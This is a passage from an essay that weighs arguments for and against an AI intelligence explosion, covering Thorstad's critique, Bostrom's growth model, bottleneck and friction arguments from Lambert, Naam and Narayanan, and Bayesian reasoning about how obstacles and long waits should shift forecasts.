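Thorstad invited advocates to supply a plausible measure that shows consistent exponential growth, and wrote that nobody had. One candidate is the time horizon, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses to reflect the length of tasks a system can complete. Ord reports that the time horizon has grown exponentially, or perhaps faster, in recent years. But he warns that it could rise to infinity while a system still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning. The time horizon shows the kind of growth Thorstad asked for, but it may not measure the kind of intelligence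 an explosion would require.

The choice of scale is also a problem for Thorstad's definition. In 2025 he conceded to podcast host Jacob Haimes, in *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, that doubts about the word "intelligence" don't defeat the hypothesis, because one could replace it with a bundle of a hundred IQ tests, reasoning tests and benchmarks. But a bundle of test scores has no natural scale, so whether it is accelerating depends partly on how one combines the scores. Hyperbolic growth is less sensitive to this choice, because if a quantity goes to infinity on a fixed date, so does its logarithm.

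### Low probability and weak support

Thorstad argues that people should give the intelligence explosion hypothesis a low probability until its advocates provide strong evidence for it, which he thinks they have not done. He says explicitly that he is not claiming an explosion is physically impossible. He calls the hypothesis "extraordinary", meaning that it has a low probability before anyone presents evidence for it. Advocates therefore need to do more than show that an explosion is possible, that existing evidence doesn't rule it out, or that a few considerations suggest it.

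This leaves him free to change his mind, but his wording is not always so careful. The abstract of his working paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2022), called the growth assumptions "implausible", while the published abstract calls them "undersupported", which is a weaker criticism because a claim can lack support without being unlikely. Elsewhere in the published article he writes that it "should be uncontroversial" that the hypothesis is false, though he allows that others may disagree. His five reasons do not establish this claim, which is much stronger than a demand for better evidence.

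Thorstad examines the two main philosophical defences to show that the support is weak. Chalmers supports his proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, whose modest advantage as a designer over ordinary people led to the computer. Thorstad makes two sound objections to this example. The first is that it comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it is no guide to later returns. The second is that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but far less able to design computers.

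The other defence comes from Bostrom, who suggested in *Superintelligence* (2014) several ways a system might improve quickly, such as simplifying the first brain emulation or giving an AI the Library of Congress to read. Thorstad finds these improvements plausible but sees no reason to think they would be enough for an explosion, and notes that humanity already has the Library of Congress. Bostrom also suggested that one clever software insight might be all that is missing. Thorstad thinks this restates the hypothesis without evidence that the insight exists.

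### From slowing to halting

Thorstad's wording also shifts on bottlenecks. He first says that a single bottleneck is enough to "slow" growth, but in his summary a few pages later he says that one is enough to "halt an intelligence explosion".

If he means that improvement would stop, nothing in his discussion of bottlenecks supports that. He defines a bottleneck as something that hinders improvement until people can overcome it, and a process limited to ten times its old speed has not stopped. He may mean instead that improvement would continue too slowly to count as an explosion. That could be true, depending on how much the bottleneck slows it.

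The size of a bottleneck and how long it lasts matter much more than whether it exists. Suppose that human researchers could double the intelligence of AI every two years, and that automation makes the work ten times faster, the most that his example allows. A doubling would then take 2.4 months, and ten doublings, slightly more than a thousandfold rise, would take two years. Most people would call that an explosion, even though a tenth of the process never got any faster. If engineers could speed up only half the process, the work could go at most twice as fast, and the same rise would take at least ten years. A bottleneck might also get worse, for instance if each generation of AI needed longer experiments than the last.

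After Riley Harris (2024), in *Summary*, described Thorstad's article on the Effective Altruism Forum, several readers attacked the argument about bottlenecks. One of them, RobertM, wrote that it "proves too much", because bottlenecks had not kept programs from becoming superhuman at chess and Go. On this view, an intelligent search finds ways around bottlenecks. But these games are a favourable case, because a program can easily play itself millions of times, while a researcher who wants to test an idea for a large AI model may have to train one.

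Another commenter, calebp, argued that the inputs to AI progress can replace one another. Developers who run short of data can design algorithms that need less of it, or use computing power to generate more. If better algorithms are hard to find, developers can add data and computing power instead. To the extent that this works, the tenfold limit applies only to steps that have no substitute. This is a better reply than the one about chess, but several of these substitutions use more computing power, so a shortage of computing power would be harder to get around.

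RobertM also asked what evidence, short of an explosion, would convince Thorstad. In the article, Thorstad gives a partial answer by asking for a clear measure of intelligence and reasons to expect high growth to continue over many orders of magnitude. The second demand is fair, given the size of the claim, but nobody can measure the returns to research many generations ahead. Someone who insists on direct evidence of those returns will therefore remain unconvinced until very late, even if the hypothesis is true.

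### Eighteen months or twenty years

In Bostrom's model, intelligence rises at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it ("recalcitrance"). Bostrom supposes that people have been doubling a system's capacity every 18 months with constant effort, so each further unit of capacity would be easier to add than the last. The system then begins to contribute effort in proportion to its own intelligence.

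According to Thorstad, the first doubling in this model takes 7.5 months. A thousandfold increase takes 17.9 months, and the curve reaches infinity at 18 months. These figures apply if the system and its human developers contribute equally at the start. If the system contributed nothing, the ten doublings needed for a thousandfold increase would take 18 months each, or 15 years in total, so feedback shortens the process by more than 13 years in this model.

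Thorstad contrasts the model with ordinary exponential growth. Doubling every two years would also produce a thousandfold rise, but it would take 20 years. The table compares these cases with the tenfold speed-up described above and with growth of 2 per cent a year.

| How intelligence grows | Time to a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|
| Bostrom's model | 17.9 months |
| Doubling every 2.4 months | 2 years |
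| Doubling every 18 months | 15 years |
| Doubling every 2 years | 20 years |
| 2 per cent a year | 349 years |

The 20-year rise ends at the same level as Bostrom's, about eighteen and a half years later. For anyone who cares only whether superintelligence will exist, this is a delay. But it contradicts Bostrom's forecast that the rise would very likely take minutes, days, months or a few years. It is also too slow for Harris's description of the hypothesis, which allows "years or months at the most". It doesn't contradict Chalmers, who allowed decades, or Loosemore and Goertzel, who were willing to count a rise lasting a century as an intelligence explosion.

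The shape of a growth curve is a poor guide to whether a rise is explosive in the sense most people care about, which is how much happens in how little time. If an explosion required percentage growth to accelerate, steady doubling would never qualify, however high it went. That would exclude not only doubling every two years but also doubling every week, which produces a thousandfold rise in ten weeks. The same definition would include a hyperbolic curve that was not due to reach infinity for a thousand years.

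Slower growth would be a more serious objection if growth kept slowing. Gains that shrink quickly enough add up to a limited total, so intelligence might never rise a thousandfold. Of the obstacles Thorstad raises, the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas is the one that could have this effect, if nothing offset it.

### Whether research effort can outgrow the difficulty of ideas

Jaime Sevilla, the director of the research group Epoch AI, replied to this point under Harris's post. Having read only the summary, Sevilla suspected that Thorstad was conflating a fast takeoff with one that is slow but still hyperbolic. He cited work by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu in which growth can be hyperbolic despite strong diminishing returns. Suppose, for example, that diminishing returns make each doubling of AI capability take twice as much research as the last, but each doubling also increases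 the AI workforce fourfold. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before.

Thorstad answered that his article never called diminishing returns a decisive obstacle. "Of course they aren't", he wrote, because one can always assume enough growth to offset them. He had given them as one of five reasons for doubt, and was asking for an argument strong enough to overcome those reasons. This is a fair account of his argument. His answer also means that diminishing returns alone can't refute the hypothesis, and the dispute is about whether the offsetting growth is realistic.

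Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom's model depends on the same question. He says that Bostrom misread history, because the effort needed for each doubling in hardware performance grew eighteenfold instead of staying constant, and intelligence did not rise in proportion to hardware. He concludes that improvement has been getting harder, and that growth would therefore not even be exponential under Bostrom's own model.

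The correction about effort weakens the argument less than he suggests. Bostrom's "recalcitrance" is the effort needed for one more unit of capacity, not for one more doubling. By 2014 a doubling took eighteen times as much effort as in 1971, but it also added about three million times as many transistors, so the effort per extra transistor had fallen by a factor of more than 100,000. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, and their number had grown with the chips' capacity, the workforce would have grown three-million-fold. An eighteenfold increase was enough to keep up the pace, so the doublings would have come faster and faster. With this correction alone, Bostrom's model still gives hyperbolic growth.

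That calculation leaves out factories and experiments and assumes that a million programs do a million times the work of one, so it is not a forecast. But it shows that Thorstad's case against the model depends mostly on his claim that intelligence has lagged behind hardware, and Elo ratings are part of the evidence for that claim.

Sevilla also argued that standard models of economic growth predict hyperbolic growth if AI can do most economically useful tasks and people can turn economic output into more AI workers. Thorstad replied that his article was about a technological singularity, not an economic one. He said economists generally regard the idea of an economic singularity as a fringe view worth discussing. Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, doubted that the two could be separated, because economists generally believe technological innovation is the main cause of long-run growth.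 Harris was more sympathetic to Thorstad and pointed out that an AI able to do most jobs might still be unable to overpower humanity.

In this exchange, Thorstad usefully distinguished accelerating growth, where the rate keeps rising, from accelerated growth, where the rate has jumped to a higher level. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt had proposed using "singularity" for growth that accelerates a lot, such as an economy expanding more than tenfold in a decade. Steady growth of 26 per cent a year would achieve that, and it would be accelerated but not accelerating. Thorstad is right that evidence for such an economy would not be evidence for Bostrom's curve. But such an economy would still be an enormous change, and his arguments against accelerating growth do not rule it out.

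They also disagreed about history, which affects how extraordinary the hypothesis is. Sevilla said that accelerating growth had been normal for most of human history. Thorstad called this "deeply misleading" because he thought economies had moved from slower kinds of growth to faster ones, none of which was itself accelerating. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that this sounded very much like growth that had accelerated over time. If growth has sped up repeatedly, another increase would be less extraordinary. But a thousandfold rise in intelligence within 18 months would still be extraordinary, and the historical record does little to support it.

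### Weak and strong versions

In a longer reply, *Rebooting the Singularity*, the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Forethought's Tom Davidson (2025) separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, has much better arguments in its favour and faces less compelling objections. They also defend the strong version, using evidence about progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when strong growth would occur. Kirk-Giannini (2025) summed up their view by saying that the hypothesis has more good arguments for it, and fewer against it, than many philosophers assume.

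Thorstad rejected the first strategy when he spoke to Haimes a few months later, though he did not name the paper. He complained that people had begun to defend a "weak singularity hypothesis", on which AI will improve, but not necessarily at an accelerating rate or to a level orders of magnitude beyond humans. He called this "an entirely different claim" that needs its own discussion, and accused its defenders of using the word "weak" to back away from earlier claims.

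Thorstad is right that evidence for a modest claim does not support an ambitious one. But he told Haimes that until very recently everybody had agreed that the singularity was about accelerating growth, though his own article mentions that Chalmers modelled it with exponential growth. Good predicted an "explosive" development in science without specifying a curve. Some people may be retreating from earlier claims, but others never made the claim that Thorstad is refuting.

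Thorstad does think the difference matters for safety. He argues that if superintelligence emerged more slowly, rivals would have time to compete and people would have time to react, so it would be harder to show that a single AI system could take control of the world. He welcomes attempts to argue for catastrophic risk without the singularity hypothesis, but thinks this takes more work. The extra time to compete and react is a good reason not to treat a slow rise as merely a delayed fast one, but it is no reason to think a slow rise won't happen.

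The second strategy more directly meets his request for evidence. He acknowledged to Haimes that some people had built models to counter his argument, though he had more often received other responses. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) likewise argues from empirical evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research.

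Such models have to assume something about how much research a growing number of AI systems would do. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson assume by default that the effective number of AI researchers grows in proportion to effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. A commenter on their paper objected that identical copies of an AI would not bring the new ideas and different training that new human colleagues do. Kirk-Giannini asked readers to imagine copying Ava, a talented researcher at a leading laboratory. Her copies could learn new skills and work on different problems, whereas a laboratory that hired more people would have to accept less and less able ones. The commenter agreed that a few copies would help about in proportion to their number, but thought that a company made up entirely of Avas would share all her blind spots. (The same discussion turned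 up two mistakes in figures that the paper had taken from another study, one of them a misplaced decimal point that had made the lower end of a range ten times too small. Kirk-Giannini accepted both.)

The commenter is probably right that a million Avas would do less than a million times the work of one. This slows growth, but growth still accelerates unless the difficulty of the research rises faster than the effort. In the chip example, if effort grew only with the cube root of the number of copies, three million copies would supply about 140 times the effort of one, well above the eighteenfold increase needed. Returns may diminish much more sharply in AI software research than in chip research.

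## The view that obstacles keep progress gradual however capable AI becomes

Some sceptics accept that AI already helps to build better AI, and will help more each year, but still expect progress to stay gradual. They think whenever researchers overcome one obstacle, another takes its place or the remaining work gets harder. If they are right, removing any single obstacle, such as a shortage of chips or programmers, would not cause an explosion.

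Readers can easily miss how much these sceptics concede, because people use "recursive self-improvement" in different ways. METR (2026) notes that some writers use it for any feedback from AI capabilities to AI improvement, while others reserve it for fully autonomous growth or feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. METR avoids the term and asks whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration". The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reserves the term for faster-than-exponential growth, so when he denies that recursive self-improvement is happening, he is not denying the feedback loop.

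### Lossy self-improvement

In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), Lambert says an intelligence explosion needs three things. Models must be able to keep improving themselves, each model must bring a bigger improvement than the last, and the process must not lose efficiency. He thinks friction undermines all three, and calls his alternative "lossy self-improvement". He still expects "momentous, socially destabilizing changes" within a few years, but thinks that in retrospect the trend will look "more linear than exponential". He doesn't name the quantity that would grow linearly, so his forecast has the same problem of scale as Thorstad's chess ratings.

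One source of friction is that AI can automate only narrow kinds of research. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error in predicting text, but a model with a lower error isn't always more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert says that over 90 per cent of the challenge in post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant, is getting the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance without damaging the model's other abilities. He also recalls that AutoML, a field that aimed to automate model design, caused excitement during his doctorate but never changed his job. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, likewise doubts that automating AI research would rapidly produce superintelligence across all domains. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise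 for it.

Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running more agents in parallel. A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four agents, and some people can make use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day. He expects AI managers to have the same problem. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. He concludes that the final bottleneck will be the intuition of the best few researchers and the time it takes to run experiments.

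His last source of friction is resources and politics. Companies must decide who gets computing power and which projects to bet on, and he doubts that they will hand billions of dollars' worth of computing power to AI systems working alone. This is the only one of the three frictions that he explicitly calls permanent, saying it "will never get removed", but he also says it isn't substantial.

A bottleneck can be severe without coming back once it is removed. Lambert illustrates the limit on parallel agents with Amdahl's law, the rule behind Thorstad's tenfold limit. But if the part nobody can speed up is the intuition of a few researchers, an AI with equally good intuition would remove the limit. Intuition would then be a barrier that has to be overcome only once, as the delay view holds.

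Lambert's argument that progress stays gradual however capable AI becomes requires AI research to keep getting harder. He relies on the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's term for the idea that the more scientists understand about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. The passage Lambert quotes cites as evidence the number of patents per thousand people, which peaked between 1850 and 1900. This is weak evidence about AI, because patents vary enormously in value and a fall in patents per person doesn't show that total progress slowed. The difficulty of research would also have to grow faster than a workforce of AI researchers that developers can copy.

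In 2025, Lambert criticised *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly takes over AI research, and a reader on Interconnects pressed him on a similar gap. The reader said that the first two sections of the criticism didn't seem to conflict with an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, and that only the claim that AI wouldn't greatly accelerate research seemed to.

By September, Lambert (2026) was more specific. In *Where I stand on RSI*, he expected AI to make the cycle of designing and testing experiments ten times faster in the near future, but not forming hypotheses or building intuition. He thought that people's understanding would improve only marginally, and that AI would mainly help laboratories sustain progress as its costs grew exponentially. He would change his mind if AI made "foundational, imagination-based" breakthroughs.

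He also discussed an interview in which researchers estimated when AI would make AI researchers ten times as productive. John Schulman said about two years. Charlie O'Neill said five to ten, because people would still have to absorb information and decide which experiment to run next. O'Neill names nearly the same bottleneck as Lambert but expects it to ease within a decade, so it would only delay an intelligence explosion.

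Lambert's forecasts about capabilities have been too cautious in at least one respect. In March he thought it unclear which tasks AI would master in 2026 outside coding and using a computer through typed commands. By late November AI had helped to solve two Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics. He had already called progress in mathematics an exception in September, because work in most fields is harder to check. This distinction is reasonable, but it makes his view depend on AI research being more like those other fields than like mathematics.

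### How strong the feedback is

The technology writer Ramez Naam criticised the idea of an intelligence explosion in 2014 and again in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). In the later piece, he estimated from the best data available that the feedback loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He still expected AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology, and he added that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

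In a simplified model of such a gap, each gain in AI capability leads, through better research, to a further gain k times as large. An initial gain of 1 grows to a total of 1 + k + k² + …, which equals 1/(1 − k) if k is less than 1. A loop five times too weak to sustain itself has k = 0.2, which gives a total of 1.25. A loop ten times too weak has k = 0.1, which gives 1.11. Feedback would therefore add between 11 and 25 per cent to the progress that people and extra chips produced.

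Part of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which used 124 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher, according to *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026). If the two are related by a power law, each doubling of tokens went with about 7 per cent more experiments.

Plotting different quantities could give a different answer. The number of experiments does not measure how much researchers learn from each one. If a shortage of chips limits how many experiments they can run, they may use the extra tokens to choose better ones, and a graph of the number of experiments would not show the benefit. The tokens might also be mostly wasted. Distinguishing between these possibilities would require plotting the improvement in the resulting models.

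The choice of axes matters even more in Naam's comparison of agent teams. He finds that adding agents solves many problems faster but adds much less to intelligence, by which he means the ability to solve harder problems. One of his graphs compares these measured gains with the gains that models of an explosion assume. It scales each curve so that the gain from one to ten agents equals one unit, then extends the curves to a billion agents, where they are orders of magnitude apart.

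Two invented curves show how this can happen. On each, one unit is the gain from going from one agent to ten. If a score rises by the same amount each time the number of agents grows tenfold, going from one agent to a billion adds nine units. If output instead grows with the square root of the number of agents, the same increase adds about 14,600 units. But if the score is a logarithm of output, as an Elo rating is of a player's odds, a team whose output grows with the square root of its size also gains exactly nine units on the score, so both curves could describe the same team. One has to check that the measured curve and the assumed curve describe the same quantity before concluding that the models of an explosion are wrong. Naam himself warns that there is less experimental data than he would like.

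The economist Noah Smith published both articles on his blog. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) says one of Naam's main arguments was that there was no sign yet of accelerating progress. That argument has weakened, because in November METR reported that AI progress at Anthropic had accelerated, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. This doesn't refute Naam's estimate, because a weak feedback loop can speed up progress without sustaining itself.

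It is also unclear how long his estimate is supposed to hold. In September he saw no evidence for a sudden explosion "anytime soon", and in October he concluded that "today's feedback loop" was probably too weak. Both statements are about the present. If the loop's strength doubled every year, a fivefold gap would close in 2.3 years and a tenfold gap in 3.3, so the weakness he measured would only delay an explosion.

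His stronger claim is that diminishing returns would remain even if fully autonomous AIs did all the research and coding. That is probably true, but they could still be too mild to prevent an explosion. To show that progress will stay gradual however capable AI becomes, he would have to show that the loop cannot become strong enough to overcome them as AI improves. He doesn't claim to have shown this, and asks readers to keep updating his conclusion as the data change.

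### The work that nobody can specify

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a broader theory of why technological change is gradual, which doesn't require AI to stop improving. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but still count as "normal" in their sense. They reject the common picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They also warned that people drawn to their thesis by the disappointing launch of GPT-5 might not have understood it.

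In September 2026 Anthropic published a chart of how much of its AI development it had automated, and some readers took it as a sign that an intelligence explosion was close. Narayanan replied that each item in the following list is different from the next: task delegation, task automation, process automation, faster progress, recursive self-improvement, and an intelligence explosion. He uses "recursive self-improvement" here in one of its narrower senses.

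A laboratory could get stuck at several points. A researcher who delegates a task may still have to check and correct the result. A team may automate every task on its list but still need someone to write the list and combine the results. An automated process may produce more code or papers without more progress. Even if progress speeds up, the feedback may be too weak to keep it accelerating.

Narayanan supports this view with precedents from software and science. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code. He says they ship moderately faster, but it is unclear whether users have benefited, and the teams still need engineers. In science, individual researchers have become more productive while collective progress has slowed by most measures. AI may make this worse, because people who use the same few models tend to end up with similar ideas.

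He expects people to keep doing what he calls "interstitial" tasks, which are essential but hard to formalise. People can hand AI any work they understand well enough to specify as a task, which leaves them the work between those tasks. When agents write the code and run the experiments, for example, someone may still have to judge whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug, or whether the project is still worth pursuing. He therefore predicts that even automating 100 per cent of tasks in most cognitive jobs would not cause a sudden jump.

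On this view, automation could keep creating new obstacles because each newly automated task needs someone to connect it with the others. Automation therefore moves human work around without eliminating it. But the prediction can't fail if work counts as a "task" only after AI has learned to do it. To test it fairly, researchers would have to specify some of this connecting work in advance and see whether people continue to do it.

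Some of that work may not stay with them for long. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and perhaps within months. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics in that AI can practise on problems with easily checked answers and make progress by persisting and by connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. But he doesn't think present models can replace people everywhere. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says he has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive.

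Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, replies that AI has improved most on tasks with checkable answers. He cites a study in which agents could do the engineering for a research project but couldn't choose good hypotheses or recognise that an approach had failed. Narayanan mentions similar results from his own research but doesn't base his argument on them, because AI might overcome these limitations in the near future. He is right not to, since agents' current limitations are evidence for a delay, and he needs a reason to think that some work will stay with people however capable agents become.

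The difficulty of specifying interstitial work isn't a sufficient reason to think progress will stay gradual however capable AI becomes. People already do this work without a full specification, learning it from examples, practice and colleagues' reactions, and a sufficiently capable AI could presumably learn it in a similar way. It might take much longer to learn than coding did, because feedback is slow and there is no automatic way to grade the answers, but that would again only be a delay.

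Narayanan also expects people to stay involved because he thinks they should. He calls the human bottleneck "a good thing" and essential for keeping control of AI. He thinks regulators should pay more attention to fully automated development loops than to how much computing power a company uses. A bottleneck kept for this reason would last as long as laboratories and governments chose to maintain it, even if AI could do the work.

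In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that his framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He also argued that nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. That could be true even if an intelligence explosion took place inside the laboratory, since hospitals, courts and factories would still need time to change how they work. Slow adoption of AI is therefore not evidence that its capabilities are improving slowly.

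### Direction, speed and scale

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) describes a "superintelligence perspective" with three predictions: AI will soon automate most of the work of building AI, this will quickly lead to superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Each prediction makes a claim about the direction, speed and scale of change. Williams is broadly sympathetic to sceptics of this perspective, but thinks their arguments show at most that the predictions are wrong about speed and scale. Self-improvement may be slower than predicted, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and the transformation of society more gradual.

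He also thinks none of these arguments is decisive, so sceptics must accept that they might be wrong. Past forecasts support his caution. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with a proven record gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it achieved one in July 2025.

Williams's distinction is useful, but an explosion is rapid by definition, so forecasters who are wrong enough about speed are also wrong about whether one will happen. An error about scale can be even more serious. If AI levelled off slightly above the best human experts, the forecasters would have been right about the direction, but an explosion could never produce superintelligence.

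Lambert quotes a similar judgement by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who expects people who predict an explosion within a few years to be "directionally correct" but "factually wrong". Ngo predicts that superintelligence won't arrive within the next eight years, but that change will feel fast enough to make those people seem right. Lambert says this is close to his own view. But a sudden explosion in the ninth year would fit Ngo's prediction as well as decades of gradual progress would, so someone who expects only a delay could also accept it.

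Gradual progress can be very fast. Smith wrote in his preface to Naam's September article that the AI of 2040 will look "godlike" whether or not there is an explosion, and in November he questioned whether safety debates should focus on one. Patel points out that models went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. If AI made AI research ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, that much progress would take less than four months. A government that needed a year to pass a law would face ten years' worth of change before the law took effect. That could be very dangerous even if the pace never rose again, so arguing against an explosion is not enough to show that AI is safe.

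### How to tell renewed friction from delay

The two views differ on how the time between one AI system and its successor will change. Suppose that researchers take twelve months to develop a successor, spending six on writing code, four on running experiments and two on deciding what to try next. If AI then takes over the coding and does it almost instantly, and nothing else changes, the next successor takes six months. On the delay view, people and AI then shorten the experiments and the decisions too, and the development time keeps falling.

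If friction keeps returning as AI improves, the steps that remain take longer. Larger models might need seven months of experiments and harder problems might need five months of thought, so a generation would still take twelve months even if AI did all the coding. Evidence for this view would be a generation time that stops falling while AI takes over more of the work. This is a fair test only if each generation brings a similar gain, because a company can shorten the generation time by releasing smaller improvements more often. The test must also account for growth in chips and spending, which could shorten the generation time without any help from AI.

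According to Naam, Anthropic says stronger models play a key part in keeping progress at its present speed, as one would expect if the work were getting harder about as fast as AI was getting better at it. But METR's November assessment, as Williams describes it, found that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, probably mostly because of AI. A single speed-up of this size could be the start of an explosion or a one-time gain. Further speed-ups as automation increases would favour the view that obstacles only delay an explosion.

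Progress could still be rapid if the generation time stopped falling, depending on how short it had become. Forethought shows that singular growth, which passes every finite level before a fixed date, requires the generation time to approach zero rapidly. A minimum of one week would rule out singular growth, but Chalmers's 49 generations would still take less than a year. With a minimum of four months, they would take more than sixteen years.

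The test will also be much more informative once AI does nearly all the work. If the generation time levels off while people still make the main decisions, those decisions may be the next obstacle that AI removes. If AI has taken over those decisions too, and the generation time still stays at several months through several more generations of better AI, it will be much harder to argue that an explosion is only delayed.

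## When a delay is evidence that it will never happen

If the time between AI generations stopped falling after AI had taken over the research, that would be much stronger evidence against an intelligence explosion than a chip shortage lasting a few years. An obstacle is stronger evidence the more surprising it would be if an explosion were coming, and we can use probability theory to measure this.

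### How much an obstacle counts against a claim

Suppose someone gives the eventual claim a probability of 0.8 and then learns that AI companies can't buy enough chips. They would have expected a shortage at some point anyway, because demand often grows faster than anyone can build factories. They put the chance of a shortage at 90 per cent if there will one day be an explosion, and 95 per cent if there never will. (These figures are illustrative, as are the probabilities in the later examples.)

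Before the news, the probability of both a shortage and an explosion was 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the probability of a shortage without an explosion was 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19. Given the shortage, the probability of an explosion is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.19), or about 0.79. The shortage may delay the industry by years, but it lowers the probability of an eventual explosion by only about one percentage point.

The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here the ratio is 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, so odds of 4 to 1 become about 3.8 to 1. If the ratio were 1, even a very severe obstacle would leave the odds unchanged.

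Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.5 to the speed claim, that the rise to superintelligence will be fast. AI then takes over most AI research, but every new generation still needs a year of experiments. Beforehand, they would have given this outcome a probability of 0.3 if the speed claim were true, since a few long generations might each bring an enormous gain, and 0.9 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is one third, so the probability of the speed claim falls to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.45) = 0.25.

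An obstacle can also be evidence that an explosion will eventually happen. If AI has become so useful that companies are buying every chip they can, the resulting shortage might be slightly more likely in a world where an explosion is coming. With the two percentages swapped, the shortage would raise the probability of an eventual explosion from 0.8 to 0.81.

The starting probability matters too. Someone who agrees with Thorstad that the burden of proof is on advocates might start at 0.1, and the original shortage would lower this only to about 0.095. The two people would still disagree almost as much, because the shortage has little to do with their disagreement.

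The evidence in published arguments is often weaker than it looks, with a likelihood ratio closer to 1. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that spending on AI research is bringing diminishing returns. He reports that annual spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 points in 2025. But no model can score more than 100 per cent, so the gains had to shrink as scores approached that limit, whether or not an explosion was coming. The rise in spending is also weak evidence, because companies would spend more if they thought an explosion was close.

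### Waiting without result

El Louadi also treats the length of the wait as evidence. He writes that nobody has observed what Good described in the sixty years since Good's article, and he thinks this "demands a Bayesian update toward skepticism of near-term existential catastrophe".

A long wait does count against the claim that something will ever happen. But it can also make the event more likely in the near future, as Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, explain. They imagine someone looking for a letter that has an 80 per cent chance of being in a desk. The desk has eight drawers, and the letter is equally likely to be in any of them. In general, let L₀ be the starting probability that the letter is in the desk, n the number of drawers, and i the number that the person has opened and found empty. Then:

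- the chance that the letter is in the desk at all is L₀(n − i)/(n − iL₀);
- the chance that it is in the next drawer is L₀/(n − iL₀).

After seven empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen from 0.80 to 0.33, while the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 0.10 to 0.33.

The same reasoning applies to an intelligence explosion. Suppose a forecaster spreads a probability of 0.8 evenly over the next hundred years and puts the other 0.2 on "never". This is like drawing one of 25 slips of paper at random, with four slips for each period of twenty years and five marked "never". If twenty years pass without an explosion, we can remove four slips. Of the 21 that remain, 16 have dates, so the chance that an explosion will ever happen has fallen from 0.80 to 0.76. But four of the 21 are for the next twenty years, so the chance of an explosion in that period has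 risen from 0.16 to 0.19.

Falk and colleagues describe a geneticist waiting for his dean to call between ten and eleven. By half past ten he thought it less likely that the dean would call at all, yet he was more nervous about putting another batch of flies to sleep, because they could wake up and escape while he was on the phone. Both reactions were reasonable. Someone preparing for an intelligence explosion could likewise become less sure that it will ever happen and still have more reason to be ready soon.

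Most people find this hard. Falk and colleagues gave 61 students problems about the desk and about waiting for a late bus. None of the students who tried to calculate the probabilities got them all right, and only 12 of the 61 saw that one probability falls while the other rises. Many kept the chance for the whole desk at 80 per cent, however many drawers were empty. Others kept the chance for each unopened drawer at 10 per cent, so each empty drawer lowered the total by ten percentage points.

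Both mistakes are easy to make about AI. An advocate might say that years without an explosion don't change the probability that one will eventually happen. A critic might subtract 0.16 from that probability for every twenty such years, which would lower it to 0.64 after the first twenty instead of the correct 0.76.

In these examples, the chance for the near future rises only because the search has an end. Falk and colleagues also consider a man trying keys in the dark who is too drunk to remember which ones he has tried. Each failure lowers both the chance that he has the right bunch and the chance that the next key will work. An explosion with no latest possible date is more like this case. Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that an explosion is possible, and that if it is, it has a 2 per cent chance of happening in each year that it hasn't happened yet. The table compares this forecast with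 the one that spreads the 0.8 over a century.

| Years without an explosion | Ever, if spread over a century | Next 20 years, if spread over a century | Ever, with no end date | Next 20 years, with no end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
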